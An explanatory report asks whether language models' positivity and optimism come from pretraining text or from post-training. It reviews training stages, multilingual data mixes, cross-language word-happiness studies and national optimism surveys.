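# Which dispositions of language models come from pretraining text and which from post-training

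## What the question means and how it can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting the next piece of text, over and over. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large collection of text, mostly written by people. In post-training, developers turn that predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The finished assistant has steady habits, which might include sounding cheerful whatever the topic or avoiding taking sides on immigration. Either phase could produce such a habit.

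Positivity is a useful test case because human writing is positive on average, and more so in some languages than in others. If a model's tone comes from human writing, it should show the same differences between languages, whereas a tone that comes from training as an assistant might be equally positive in all of them.

### From text predictor to assistant

Before pretraining, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that did follow more probable. Trillions of repetitions produce a base model. A base model may answer a question or continue with more questions, because lists of questions also occur on the web.

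Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect example conversations and train the model to produce the answers in them. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually counts only the assistant's side of the conversation.

Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. In the older method, developers train a reward model to score answers, then train the assistant to give answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model. It measures how much each answer's probability has risen or fallen since the start of the stage, and trains the model to widen the gap between these two changes in favour of the better answer.

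Reinforcement learning covers any stage in which the model writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The score can come from a reward model, or from a program that checks a sum or runs code.

The order and number of these steps vary between developers. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents the whole sequence for two models from Swiss public institutions. Both went through SFT, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then DPO. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, also had a short final stage that aligned it with a published charter of principles. Its main SFT run used about 159 billion tokens, including images and speech, compared with roughly 19 trillion tokens of pretraining over two generations of the model. If post-training sets an assistant's tone, it does so with a very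 small part of the data.

### Where languages enter

Outsiders cannot check the language mix of most models' pretraining text. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) assessed the pretraining documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria, and only two releases met the criterion for language composition. Meta's Llama 2 met it, but the later Llama 3.1 did not. The first Apertus models did not meet it either, but their developers published the data, with token counts for each source.

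*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually multilingual corpus, with about 40 percent of the pretraining data in 1,811 languages other than English. The pool for the first stage of training contains 4,815 billion tokens of English web text, 3,557 billion tokens in other languages, and a few hundred billion tokens of code and mathematics. English makes up about 56 percent of that pool. By contrast, the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how the developers filtered non-English documents out of their collection of PDFs and used only the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia. A model trained this way is poorly suited to a test across languages, since it had little text in a second language from which to learn a tone.

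Post-training data has its own mix of languages. The table gives the figures Xu and colleagues report for Apertus 1.5, which was made by continuing to pretrain the first Apertus models.

| Stage | Text material | Part in languages other than English |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, first two stages | Web pages, PDFs, code, mathematics, legal text | 28.6% of text tokens from multilingual web pages and PDFs, 2.8% from translations |
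| SFT | 3.7 million conversations | 25.8% multilingual, a further 15.4% regional |
| Reinforcement learning | 349,300 prompts | 50,000 reasoning tasks in translation, covering 12 languages |
| DPO | 245,898 prompts | 2.4% labelled multilingual |
| Charter alignment (smaller model only) | 8,354 safety prompts | None; the prompts come from an English dataset |

For this model, the training stages that rank or criticise answers use a much higher proportion of English data than the stages that supply answers to imitate. Any effect DPO has on the model's tone in Greek or Korean must therefore carry over largely from English prompts. For one SFT collection of 286,000 non-English conversations, the developers had three other language models rewrite the assistant's answers, so their tone comes from other assistants and only indirectly from people who write in the language.

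### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a tendency in what a model says or judges that is stable across many prompts. Calling it a disposition does not imply that the model has feelings. One gloomy answer is weak evidence of a gloomy disposition, because a model usually chooses its words at random, according to probabilities it computes, and can answer the same prompt differently the next time.

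For this reason researchers work with averages. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked their models 50 questions on each of 11 topics and collected five answers to each question. A second model then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. They define a model's value on a topic such as immigration as the average of the 250 estimates for that topic.

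Studies of positivity measure four different things. Word valence is how pleasant or unpleasant people find a word, and a text's score is the average over its words. Tone is how warm or upbeat a reader or a classifier rates a whole answer. The tilt of probability estimates is optimistic if a model gives good outcomes higher chances, or bad outcomes lower ones, than the facts warrant. Stated values are the positions a model takes when asked what is right or important, as in many survey items.

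A model's tone, forecasts and survey answers can differ in how optimistic they are. Even a single sentence, such as "The tumour is not cancerous", can give excellent news in grim words. Suppose a patient asks about an operation that succeeds in 85 cases out of 100. A model can reply warmly but put the chance of success at 70 percent, which is too pessimistic. The same model might agree, on a survey, that people should look on the bright side of life. A difference between languages in one of these measures therefore doesn't prove a difference in another, and post-training could make tone more similar across languages without changing forecasts or survey answers.

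### Inheritance and uniform temperament

A language gap is the difference between two languages in a measured tendency, in human text or in one model. Inheritance is the hypothesis that a model reproduces the language gaps of the human text it was trained on. Uniform temperament is the hypothesis that post-training gives a model the same tendency in every language. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) observe in *Alignment Pretraining* that the usual focus on post-training assumes the base model is "a relatively neutral substrate" that later training shapes. Anyone who assumes this would expect something close to uniform temperament.

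Suppose human text is more positive in language A than in language B. Under inheritance, the base model scores higher in A, and so does the post-trained model, even if post-training shifts both scores. Under uniform temperament, the post-trained model scores about the same in both languages, whether or not the base model's scores differed. If the base model shows no gap, that counts against inheritance but gives little support to uniform temperament, because post-training had no difference to remove. The gap might be missing because the pretraining corpus contains a lot of English and habits learned from English carry over to other languages during pretraining.

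Mixed cases are probably more likely than the pure ones. Post-training could shrink a gap without closing it. It could also create a gap that is absent from human text, for instance by having a stronger effect in English than in a language with few example conversations.

A worked example makes the difference measurable. All the numbers in it are invented. A base model scores 6.0 for positivity in language A and 5.4 in language B, a gap of 0.6. After post-training it scores 7.0 in A and 6.9 in B, a gap of 0.1. The surviving share of the language gap is the gap after post-training divided by the gap before:

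surviving share = (post-trained A − post-trained B) ÷ (base A − base B) = 0.1 ÷ 0.6 = 1/6

The level rose in both languages, by 1.0 in A and by 1.5 in B, and one sixth of the gap remained. This model is close to uniform temperament. If the scores after post-training had been 7.0 and 6.4, the level would have risen by 1.0 in each language and the whole gap would have remained. A rise in positivity after post-training is therefore compatible with either hypothesis, and only the change in the gap distinguishes them.

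| Invented case | Base model, A / B | Post-trained model, A / B | Gap before / after | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the gap closes | 6.0 / 5.4 | 7.0 / 6.9 | 0.6 / 0.1 | 1/6 |
| The whole gap survives | 6.0 / 5.4 | 7.0 / 6.4 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 1 |
| Post-training opens a gap | 5.7 / 5.7 | 7.0 / 6.4 | 0 / 0.6 | Undefined |

The last two rows end in the same released model. Someone who could test only that model would find 7.0 in A and 6.4 in B, but could not tell whether the gap came from the human text or from post-training. Nearly equal scores, such as 7.0 and 6.9, are also ambiguous, because post-training could have narrowed a wide gap in the base model or left the base model's scores of 7.0 and 6.9 unchanged. The released score is the base model's score plus the change from post-training, so the total alone does not show how large either one is. Bhatia and colleagues make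 the same criticism of earlier research on models' values, most of which tested only finished models and so gave little insight into when the values arose.

The surviving share is also uncertain. If the gap of 0.1 has a margin of error of 0.1 either way, the share could be anywhere from zero to one third, even if the base gap is known exactly. Ceilings are a worse problem. On a scale that stops at 7, both languages in the first row would have reached the maximum, and the gap would have shrunk because the scores could go no higher.

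### Four comparisons

A base model and the post-trained model built from it share the same pretraining, so a difference between them points to post-training as a whole. To find the responsible step, researchers need versions saved between the training steps, and Xu and colleagues released their smaller model as it stood after each main stage. The comparison is complicated by the fact that base models have to be prompted differently. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, added the word "Response:" after each question to get answers reliably. Developers also now mix assistant-style material into the last part of pretraining. In the late phase of base training that *Olmo 3* describes, instruction data made up about 6 percent of 100 billion tokens, and synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning another 8 percent. A base model trained this way reflects more than human text, and if it already sounds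 like an assistant, the comparison will understate the effect of assistant-style data.

Comparing languages within one model measures the gap itself, but only if the questions mean the same in both languages and the scoring treats both alike, which is hard to guarantee. Suppose, in the first invented case, that the classifier adds 0.2 to every text in language A. The true gaps are then 0.4 before post-training and −0.1 after it, so the gap has closed and slightly reversed, and the surviving share of one sixth was an artefact. This error does not affect the change in the gap, which is −0.5 with or without it. A study that measures both languages before and after post-training is therefore much more informative than one that measures them only in a finished model.

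A third test compares models from different developers. These models share much of their web training text, so large differences between them in the same language suggest that developers' choices matter a good deal. Models' probability estimates follow this pattern, varying more between models than between languages. This weakens the simple view that models inherit their dispositions from pretraining text. It does not show that post-training causes the differences, because developers also choose, filter and weight their pretraining text, and mostly do not publish how.

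Only a deliberate change to the training data can show cause directly. Tice and colleagues pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that differed in what it said about AI systems. One version had most such text filtered out. Two others had extra synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the tokens, in which AI systems behaved well or badly. All four then went through identical SFT and DPO, so any remaining difference had to come from the pretraining data. Bhatia and colleagues instead varied the fine-tuning data, training the same four base models on two different sets of example conversations.

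The obstacle is the amount of computing required. Each of the pretraining runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, for models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Using this design to study language gaps would require two models whose pretraining differed only in how positive the text in language B was. After identical post-training, the model trained on the more positive text should still score higher in B if the inheritance hypothesis is right, whereas both should score the same if the uniform temperament hypothesis is right.

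## How positive human text is in ten languages

In 1969, Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed that people everywhere "use evaluatively positive words more frequently and diversely than evaluatively negative words", as quoted in the magazine GOOD. They called this the Pollyanna hypothesis, after a novel's heroine who finds something to be glad about in every misfortune. Researchers now often use the term "positivity bias", meaning that people rate commonly used words above neutral on average.

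A test of whether language models inherit positivity bias from their pretraining text also requires the bias to differ between languages. *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds, Clark and colleagues, 2015) measured it in ten languages and ranked Spanish highest and Chinese lowest. This ranking is the obvious human baseline for language models. There is good evidence that all ten languages lean positive, but the evidence that Spanish text is more positive than Chinese text is much weaker than the ranking suggests, because the gap may come from how people score words rather than from which words writers use.

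### Why early word lists disagreed

Boucher and Osgood relied on small studies from several cultures, and later researchers got conflicting results. Paul Rozin and colleagues analysed 100 million words of spoken and written English. According to a British Psychological Society summary, "good" appeared 795 times per million words and "bad" 153 times. Rozin's team also noted that the positive word is often the default, so English has "unhappy" but not "unsad". Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues point out in *Positivity of the English language* (2012) that Rozin's team compared the frequencies of only seven pairs of opposite adjectives.

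Other methods have found more negative words than positive ones. Schrauf and Sanchez asked people to write down as many emotion words as they could in two minutes, and people listed more negative ones, as Reagan (2017) reports in *Towards a Science of Human Stories*. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary that psychologists use to sort words into categories, marks 407 words and word stems as positive and 500 as negative, according to *Reply to Garcia et al* by Dodds and colleagues (2015).

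The balance of such a list depends on the people who compiled it. Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, showed this with three standard lists of rated words, in English, German and Spanish. The compilers had picked words to cover the whole range from unpleasant to pleasant, so each list averaged close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. Garcia and colleagues then weighted every word by how often it occurred in a trillion words of web text that Google had collected. The English average rose from 0.05 to 0.31, the German from 0.02 to 0.20 and the Spanish from −0.07 to 0.24. The averages rose because people used the pleasant words more often, although the lists did not contain more of them.

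### English words ranked by use

Kloumann and colleagues chose which words to test by frequency alone, so their list did not depend on compilers' choices. They took the 5,000 most common words from each of four English corpora: 821 million tweets, 3.3 million books from Google Books, 1.8 million New York Times articles, and the lyrics of 295,000 songs. Many words were common in more than one corpus, so the merged list had 10,222 entries.

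Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rated how happy each word made them feel, from 1 (least happy) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (most happy). Each word's score is the average of 50 ratings. "Laughter" scored highest at 8.50 and "terrorist" lowest at 1.30, while "the" (4.98) and "it" (5.02) were close to neutral.

Words rated above 5 outnumbered those rated below it in all four corpora, making up 78.8 percent of the list for books, 78.4 percent for the New York Times, 72.0 percent for Twitter and 64.1 percent for song lyrics. So English has a clear positivity bias, but its size depends on the kind of text. Books and lyrics differed by almost 15 percentage points, even though the language and the raters were the same.

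### Twenty-four corpora in ten languages

Dodds and colleagues, a team that includes the same research group, extended the method to Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, French, German, Russian, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese. They added 20 corpora to the four English ones and compiled a list of about 10,000 words for each language. When a language had several corpora, they took the most frequent words from each, moving down the rankings in step until the combined list was long enough. They counted inflected forms such as "sing" and "sang" as separate words, and they kept English words that were common in tweets in other languages.

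Native speakers again gave 50 ratings per word, about five million in total. The English scores came from Mechanical Turk. For the other languages, the translation company Appen Butler Hill recruited people who had grown up in a country where the language is spoken and had passed a listening test. Raters for Spanish were mainly in Mexico, for Portuguese in Brazil and for Arabic in Egypt. Raters for English were in the United States and India, and raters for Korean were in Korea and the United States.

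The median word scored above 5 in all 24 corpora. This strongly supports a positivity bias in these ten languages, but ten languages cannot establish that the bias is "universal", especially since six of them (English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Russian) are Indo-European.

Dodds and colleagues drew the medians as lines on a chart and did not print their values. Readers can still estimate the gaps between the medians from the supplement to the preprint, which Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) posted under the same title. For each corpus, the supplement gives a straight line relating a word's score to its rank, where rank 1 is the most common word. The line's height at rank 2,500, halfway down the 5,000 most common words, approximates their average score. For Spanish web pages, the line starts at 6.10 and falls by 0.0000555 per rank, which gives 6.10 − 0.14 = 5.96.

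The table shows this estimate for all 24 corpora. The number in brackets is the corpus's rank among the 24 when Dodds and colleagues sort them by median, with 1 as the most positive. The languages are ordered by the average score on their combined lists.

| Language | Web pages | Books | Twitter | Film and TV subtitles | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5.96 (1) | 5.84 (2) | 5.86 (3) | – | – |
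| Portuguese | 5.86 (4) | – | 5.67 (5) | – | – |
| English | – | 5.54 (6) | 5.48 (10) | – | New York Times 5.51 (7), song lyrics 5.30 (22) |
| Indonesian | – | – | 5.40 (19) | 5.40 (11) | – |
| French | 5.57 (9) | 5.43 (14) | 5.48 (16) | – | – |
| German | 5.56 (8) | 5.45 (15) | 5.52 (12) | – | – |
| Arabic | – | – | – | 5.40 (18) | – |
| Russian | – | 5.38 (21) | 5.46 (13) | 5.39 (17) | – |
| Korean | – | – | 5.35 (20) | 5.17 (23) | – |
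| Chinese | – | 5.17 (24) | – | – | – |

The largest gap, between Spanish web pages and Chinese books, is about 0.8 points, or a tenth of the 1-to-9 scale. Most languages are much closer together. Indonesian ranks fourth even though both of its corpora have lower estimated averages than every French and German corpus, so its rank probably depends on how the researchers combined the lists.

### Does the choice of corpus explain the order?

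No kind of text is available for all ten languages. The Chinese text comes only from books and the Arabic text only from subtitles, while the English text includes song lyrics, its least positive source. The overall ranking therefore reflects differences between kinds of text as well as between languages.

The top and bottom of the ranking hold when only corpora of the same type are compared. Spanish has the highest average in the web, book and Twitter corpora. Chinese is last of six languages for books, about 0.7 points behind Spanish, and Korean is last on Twitter and in subtitles. The middle of the ranking varies more by source. English is about 0.1 points ahead of German for books but 0.04 behind it on Twitter.

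Dodds and colleagues warn that sources do not rank in the same order in every language. They write that Google Books has a lower median than Twitter in Russian and a higher one in German and English. Their chart shows the same for Russian and English, but in German it shows a lower median for books than for Twitter. In French and Spanish, books have higher medians than Twitter, although the estimated averages in the table are slightly lower for books. These differences are too small to be used to predict how a model should behave.

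Even the same kind of source, such as Google Books, may contain a different mix of novels, textbooks and official publications in Chinese than in Spanish, and word counts alone can't separate the effect of subject matter on positivity from the effect of language.

### Do people score the same meaning in the same way?

To check whether the ratings agreed across languages, Dodds and colleagues used Google Translate to translate each word into another language and back. They kept the word pairs in which the original word returned and both words were on the lists. They then correlated the scores for each of the 45 pairs of languages. The correlations ran from 0.73 to 0.89, with the highest between Spanish and Portuguese, and 0.79 between Spanish and Chinese. Some word pairs were bad matches, such as English "lying", which raters mostly took to mean telling falsehoods, and Spanish "acostado",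 which means lying down.

High correlations mean that people in different countries largely agree on which words are happier than others. They are compatible with a large difference in level, because adding half a point to every Spanish score would leave all the correlations unchanged. The spread of the scores can differ too, and for Spanish and Chinese it differs a lot. The supplement to the preprint gives a conversion line for each pair of languages, and the line for this pair is:

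Spanish score = 1.58 × Chinese score − 2.30

A neutral score of 5 in Chinese corresponds to a mildly positive 5.6 in Spanish. A 3 in Chinese corresponds to 2.4 in Spanish, and a 7 to 8.8. Raters in Mexico used much more of the scale than raters in China.

These lines show that people who rate in Spanish give higher scores to the same meanings, by enough to account for the whole lead of Spanish in books. The average word in Chinese books, at 5.17, converts to 5.9 on the Spanish scale. It would have stayed near 5.2 if Spanish books scored higher only because their common words had happier meanings. The book averages for other languages convert to 5.8 for English, French and German and 5.9 for Russian, compared with an actual average of 5.8 for Spanish books.

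The calculation is rough because words that still match when translated in both directions are not a random sample of the vocabulary, and some of the pairs are false matches. But the agreement across five languages is evidence against treating the ranking as a measure of how cheerfully people write.

The scores may differ because Mexican raters choose higher and more extreme points on the nine-point scale, whatever the word. Or the words may carry different associations, so that the Spanish word for "family" feels warmer to a Mexican than the Chinese word does to someone in China. Ratings from bilingual people who scored both lists would help distinguish these explanations.

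Which reading is right matters for language models. A model could learn associations from text, since they affect which words occur together, but it can't learn a rating habit from text that contains no ratings. If habits explain the gap between Spanish and Chinese, pretraining text may have no such gap, and a base model that was equally positive in both languages could be reproducing its training data accurately.

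### From word scores to a text score

To score a whole text, Dodds and colleagues take the average of its word scores and count each word as often as it occurs:

h(T) = Σ f(w) × h(w) ÷ Σ f(w)

Here h(w) is the average rating of word w, f(w) is the number of times it occurs in text T, and the sums run over every rated word in T. In the phrase "the best of the best", "the" (4.98) and "best" (7.18) occur twice and "of" (4.94) occurs once. The score is (2 × 4.98 + 2 × 7.18 + 4.94) ÷ 5 = 5.85.

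Adding "never" (3.34) at the front lowers the score only to 5.43. "Never the best of the best" is discouraging, but it still scores well above neutral because the formula counts "never" as one more word instead of reversing the scores of the others. Dodds and colleagues often leave out all words with scores between 3 and 7 to get a stronger signal. Both phrases then score 7.18, since only "best" is left.

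Errors of this kind matter less in long texts. Dodds and colleagues scored *The Count of Monte Cristo* with the filter, in windows of 10,000 words. The average rose from 4.82 in one of the darker parts, about a third of the way in, to 6.32 in the last tenth. Reagan tested six word-list methods and found them generally robust for long texts but unsuitable for single sentences. A chatbot's reply of a few lines is closer in length to a sentence than to a novel, so the formula is more reliable for thousands of pooled replies than for a single reply.

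Very common words can also distort the result. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* used the English word scores to estimate how happy people were in US counties. The words "lol", "love" and "good", and pronouns such as "you" and "me", supplied about 20 percent of the positive score. People in poorer and less happy counties used these words more. Removing them raised the scores' correlation with happiness in Gallup's surveys from −0.07 to 0.16. Dodds and colleagues report strong correlations between their Twitter scores and Gallup's well-being polls for states and cities, so the agreement seems to depend on the places and the words. How positive a population's text is differs from how happy or optimistic its people are, which researchers measure with surveys.

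### The dispute over frequency

The ranking of the ten languages comes from lists on which every word counts once, not from the text formula. In "the best of the best", the three different words average 5.70 when each counts once, and 5.85 when repetitions count. Over a whole language the difference between the two methods can be much larger, because word frequencies are very unequal. Under Zipf's law, which holds roughly in all large bodies of text, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If 5,000 words followed the law exactly, the ten most common would be 0.2 percent of the word list but 32 percent of the running text, and the top hundred would make up 57 percent of the text.

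The choice of method would matter little if common and rare words had the same mix of scores. Dodds and colleagues concluded that they nearly did, and described the positivity bias as "strongly independent" of frequency. Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer disagreed in a 2015 letter to the journal, *The language-dependent relationship between word happiness and frequency*. They argued that positivity does depend on frequency, in ways that vary by language, and suspected that the survey itself had raised the scores.

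Garcia and colleagues based part of their case against the survey on a comparison with another set of English ratings, by Warriner and Kuperman. The median score in the study by Dodds and colleagues was 0.28 higher across all words, but the difference was only 0.07 for words on both lists. Garcia and colleagues blamed the cartoon faces on the rating scale, because people see a face without a smile as slightly negative. Dodds and colleagues answered that an older survey had also used faces, yet its median was lower than Warriner and Kuperman's, 5.29 against 5.44. They added that "the" and "of" scored almost exactly 5 in their survey, which would be odd if it raised every score.

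An error of 0.07 is far too small to account for the positivity bias in English, where the average is around half a point above neutral. But it is large enough to swap the ranks of French and German, and nobody knows whether this kind of survey effect is the same size in every country.

On frequency, the two sides analysed different data in different ways. Dodds and colleagues related a word's score to its rank. Garcia and colleagues related it to the logarithm of its frequency, which spreads out the most common words and squeezes the rare ones together. For English books, *Reply to Garcia et al* gives both results:

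| | Score against rank | Score against log frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The 5,000 most common in the books | The combined English list, matched to the books |
| Slope | −0.0000304 per rank | +0.089 per tenfold rise in frequency |
| Correlation | −0.042 | +0.105 |

Both lines show that common words are slightly happier than rare ones. Their slopes have opposite signs, which Dodds and colleagues point out, because rank goes up as frequency goes down. The lines differ in the size of the effect. Over the top 5,000 words, the first changes by 0.15 points, and the second changes by about 0.33 if frequencies follow Zipf's law.

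Dodds and colleagues have a good objection to the data behind the larger figure. The combined English list included words from Twitter, so the matched data for books contained "lolz", "bieber" and "tweeps". Beyond roughly the first 5,000 words, the data covered only those book words that were also common in another source. A trend in this sample may come from how the words were selected.

Their defence of rank is less convincing for running text. The line for English books predicts a score of about 5.62 for the most common words, but "the", "of" and "to" all score between 4.94 and 4.98. The line fits thousands of rarer words but not the few that make up much of most sentences. Neither analysis measures how positive the text is when every occurrence of a word is counted.

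The effect of word frequency also varies in the data from Dodds and colleagues. Over the first 5,000 ranks, the fitted score falls by 0.48 in Korean subtitles, 0.39 in English tweets and 0.28 on Spanish web pages. It hardly changes in German books and rises by 0.06 in Russian books. Garcia and colleagues were therefore right that there is no single relationship. But the relationship varies within a language as well as between languages. In Korean tweets the score falls by just 0.06, and the two Korean corpora differ more than many pairs of languages do.

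### What pretraining text adds

During pretraining, a model processes each word as often as it occurs in the text, so an average weighted by word frequency reflects its training data better than an unweighted average over a word list. The 2011 results from Garcia and colleagues are weighted this way and use web text, the main ingredient of most pretraining corpora. In these results, English is the most positive (0.31), followed by Spanish (0.24) and German (0.20). Dodds and colleagues also found English more positive than German, but they ranked Spanish first.

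The disagreement over Spanish and English may come from the word lists. Before weighting, the Spanish list was slightly negative and the English one slightly positive. Weighting raised the Spanish average by 0.30, the English by 0.27 and the German by 0.18, the same order that Dodds and colleagues found. The lists were also short (1,034 words each for English and Spanish, 2,902 for German), and psychologists had picked the words for their emotional range. The weighted averages therefore cover the emotional words on the web but not most of the neutral text around them.

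Garcia and colleagues also measured each word's self-information, −log P(w), where P(w) is the word's share of all the words in the corpus. Rarer words have higher values. Pretraining minimises nearly the same quantity, except that the model calculates the probability from the preceding text. Pleasantness correlated negatively with self-information, at −0.37 in English, −0.33 in German and −0.40 in Spanish. A model that had learned only word frequencies would therefore assign higher probability, on average, to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones among the words studied.

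Context weakens this link. When Garcia and colleagues used sequences of four words to estimate how predictable each word was, the correlations shrank to −0.25 in English, −0.05 in German and −0.16 in Spanish. They note that such estimates become less accurate with longer sequences, which could be part of the reason. Still, the first half of a murder report is likely to be followed by more unpleasant words, so the general frequency of happy words will have little influence on how a base model continues it.

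Web pages appear to be an unusually positive source. In all four languages for which Dodds and colleagues had web text, its median positivity was higher than that of books or Twitter. Some of this may have little to do with people's outlook. Garcia and colleagues mention that "home", which counts as a pleasant word, is exceptionally frequent on websites, presumably because so many pages have a link with that label. Stripping menus from web pages before pretraining would remove some of that positivity.

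Both groups took their web counts from Google collections that date from around 2006, long before developers began to filter pages for quality and add synthetic documents, so neither measured the text now used for pretraining. Researchers could apply the word scores directly to the public Apertus data. The ten-language study's research group maintains the lists on its website, Hedonometer, which has 2020 versions for English, Spanish, German, Russian and Korean.

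The ratings would need to be on a common scale before the lists could be used to compare languages. This applies even to comparisons of the change between a base model and its post-trained version, because subtracting the scores removes a constant difference between raters but not a difference in spread. Suppose post-training makes a model's vocabulary happier to the same degree in Chinese and Spanish, and its average score in Chinese rises by 0.5. By the conversion line, its score in Spanish rises by 1.58 × 0.5 = 0.79. The gap between the two languages then appears to grow by 0.29, although post-training had the same effect on both.

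## How optimistic people say they are in different countries

Dispositional optimism is a person's general expectation that good things will happen. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, which gives a human baseline that does not depend on word counts. In the main surveys, most people are optimistic, but the country rankings differ. Brazil comes first in one large survey and 48th of 61 countries in another. The rankings also do not reliably match the ranking of languages by word happiness.

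### Three ways to ask

The standard questionnaire for optimism is the revised Life Orientation Test. Six of its statements count towards the score, three of them hopeful, such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best", and three gloomy, such as "If something can go wrong for me, it will". People rate their agreement from 1 to 5, and researchers reverse the answers to the gloomy statements before averaging all six, so that people who agree with everything don't score as optimists. Someone who answers 4 to every statement gets 4 for the hopeful ones and 2 for the gloomy ones, which averages to 3, the midpoint of the scale.

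Large surveys often have room for only one question about optimism. They might ask people how much they agree with a hopeful statement, or how good they expect their life to be in five years. If people rate only one hopeful statement, researchers cannot tell optimists from people who tend to agree with statements in general.

In a third method, researchers ask people about the chances of particular events, such as divorce or a heart attack. People show unrealistic optimism if they rate bad events as less likely for themselves than for similar people, or good events as more likely. An individual can be right about this, as when a non-smoker reports a below-average risk of lung cancer. But the members of a group cannot, on average, have a lower risk than the group's average, so researchers look for the bias in group averages. In the indirect version, people estimate their own chance and other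 people's chance separately, and the researcher subtracts one from the other. In the direct version, people say how their chance compares with the average person's.

### Three surveys and their country rankings

*Optimism is universal* (Gallagher, Lopez and Pressman) used representative samples totaling 150,048 people from 142 countries. The data came from the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to rate their current life and the life they expect in five years from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best life possible for them. Lopez reports in *The International Pessimist Club Has Surprisingly Few Members* that the average rating for the future was 6.70. Only 11 percent of people expected their life to get worse.

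In *International optimism*, Baranski, Sweeny and colleagues (2020) gave the six-statement test to 15,185 people in 61 countries. Most were students, 77 percent were female and the average age was 22. The world average was 3.41, somewhat above the midpoint. About 7 percent of the variation in scores was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

The Global Flourishing Study surveys the same people every year. Its first wave covered 202,898 adults in 22 countries and territories, with nationally representative samples of between 1,473 people (Turkey) and 38,312 (the United States) (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Flourishing Study*). It measured optimism with one question, scored from 0 to 10. *When the Glass is Half Full*, a paper on childhood experiences and adult optimism, lists each country's average.

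| Survey | Measure | Highest five | Lowest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez, on the Gallup data | Expected life in five years, 0 to 10 | Ireland, Brazil, Denmark, New Zealand, United States | Zimbabwe, Egypt, Haiti, Bulgaria, Lebanon |
| Baranski and colleagues | Six statements, 1 to 5 | Estonia 3.87, Mexico 3.83, Nigeria 3.77, Kenya 3.75, Uganda 3.75 | Singapore 3.08, Japan 3.09, Hong Kong 3.09, Australia 3.12, Poland 3.12 |
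| *When the Glass is Half Full* | One question, 0 to 10 | Brazil 9.22, Indonesia 9.15, Mexico 9.06, Kenya 8.92, Nigeria 8.90 | Japan 6.74, United Kingdom 6.99, Hong Kong 7.23, Sweden 7.30, Australia 7.41 |

The Gallup ranking differs from the other two mainly because it measures how good people expect their lives to be, whether or not they expect improvement. Someone who expects their life to stay at 8 scores higher than someone who expects to rise from 3 to 6, so the measure favours countries where life is already good. New Zealand and the United States are in Gallup's top five but come 55th and 50th of 61 in the student survey. Bulgaria is in Gallup's bottom five but scores 3.49 in the student survey, above the world average.

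The two other surveys share 20 countries, and the rank correlation between them is about 0.65, where 1 would mean an identical order. Brazil is the biggest exception, and without it the correlation rises to about 0.78. In both surveys, people in many poorer countries said they were more optimistic. In the data from Baranski and colleagues, a country's optimism correlated at −0.46 with its GDP per person and at −0.54 with its life expectancy. It also correlated at 0.33 with the economic growth that the International Monetary Fund projected, so some of these students may have had good reason to expect better times.

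Students in poor countries may be unusually well off compared with the people around them. This could explain part of the pattern but not all of it, because the Global Flourishing Study sampled entire adult populations and found a similar pattern. But the link with wealth is not settled. An earlier analysis by Fischer and Chalmers, described by Baranski and colleagues, pooled 213 studies from 22 countries and found more optimism in individualist and egalitarian countries, which tend to be rich.

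### Are East Asians less optimistic?

Most early studies of unrealistic optimism used North American participants, and psychologists assumed that the bias was universal. *Unrealistic Optimism* (Joshi and Carter, 2013) reviews a study by Heine and Lehman that challenged this assumption by comparing Canadians with Japanese people. The Canadians were optimistic about both good and bad events, while the Japanese were optimistic only when they compared their risk of bad events with other people's. Heine and Lehman suspected that their method had caused even this result. They argued that people in Japan have little motive to see themselves as better than others, because their culture values ties to the group more than individual distinction.

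Later studies found that the answer depends on how researchers ask. Chang and colleagues found that Japanese participants were optimistic about everyday bad events but pessimistic about good ones. When Chang and Asakawa asked people to compare themselves with a sibling, the Japanese participants were pessimistic about bad events. Rose and colleagues asked Japanese and American participants to compare their chances directly with the average person's, and also to estimate the two chances separately. In the direct comparison, both groups were too optimistic about rare bad events and too pessimistic about common ones. This can happen without any wish to feel superior, because people may think mainly about their own chance. They may answer that a house fire is "less likely than average" for them because it is unlikely, although it is unlikely for everyone. In the separate estimates, the Japanese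 participants were much less optimistic than the Americans.

There is fairly good evidence of a difference in reported optimism between Japan and North America, but only when the question is asked in certain ways. It is less clear that the difference extends to East Asia as a whole. In the student survey, Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore had the lowest scores, but China and South Korea both scored 3.41, the world average.

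Joshi and Carter tested the cultural explanation in India, where psychologists also describe people's sense of self as closely tied to the group. They recruited 200 people in Pune and Mumbai and 87 administrative staff at an English university. Everyone estimated the chances of 11 good and 11 bad events, for themselves and for people like them. On average, the Indian participants put their own risk of bad events 5.9 percentage points below their peers' risk, and the English participants put theirs 3.4 points below. For divorce, the gap was about 10 points in India and 12 to 15 in England.

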